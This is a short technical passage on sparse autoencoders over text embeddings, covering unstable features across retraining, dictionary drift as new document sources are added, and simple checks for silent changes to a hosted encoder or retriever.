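A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can perform well overall without learning the same features each time it is trained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an SAE can work well with relatively little training data, but that reproducing the same features takes more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features account for most of the reconstruction, and that unstable ones mostly respond to rare patterns in wording.

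After an attack, an auditor may want to track rare wording. A text search is a safer way to monitor a known phrase than a dictionary feature, which may be missing after the dictionary is retrained. To compare broader themes between an old snapshot and the current one, the auditor should first encode the old snapshot again with the new dictionary.

A dictionary can also become outdated even if the encoder stays the same. If a hospital adds legal contracts to a medical corpus, for example, the existing features and labels may fit the contracts poorly. The auditor should track reconstruction error and retest a sample of labels for each major source of new documents. If the error rises for one source, the SAE probably needs training on texts from that source.

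Hosted services create a further problem because the provider may change the encoder without notice. If the service returns embeddings, an operator can embed the same hundred texts every day and check whether the vectors have changed. If it returns only search results, the operator can repeat a fixed set of queries on a small test collection that never changes. Approximate search can return different results even when the retriever is unchanged, so the operator should first measure this normal variation and investigate only larger changes. These checks can show that the retriever has changed, but not how.
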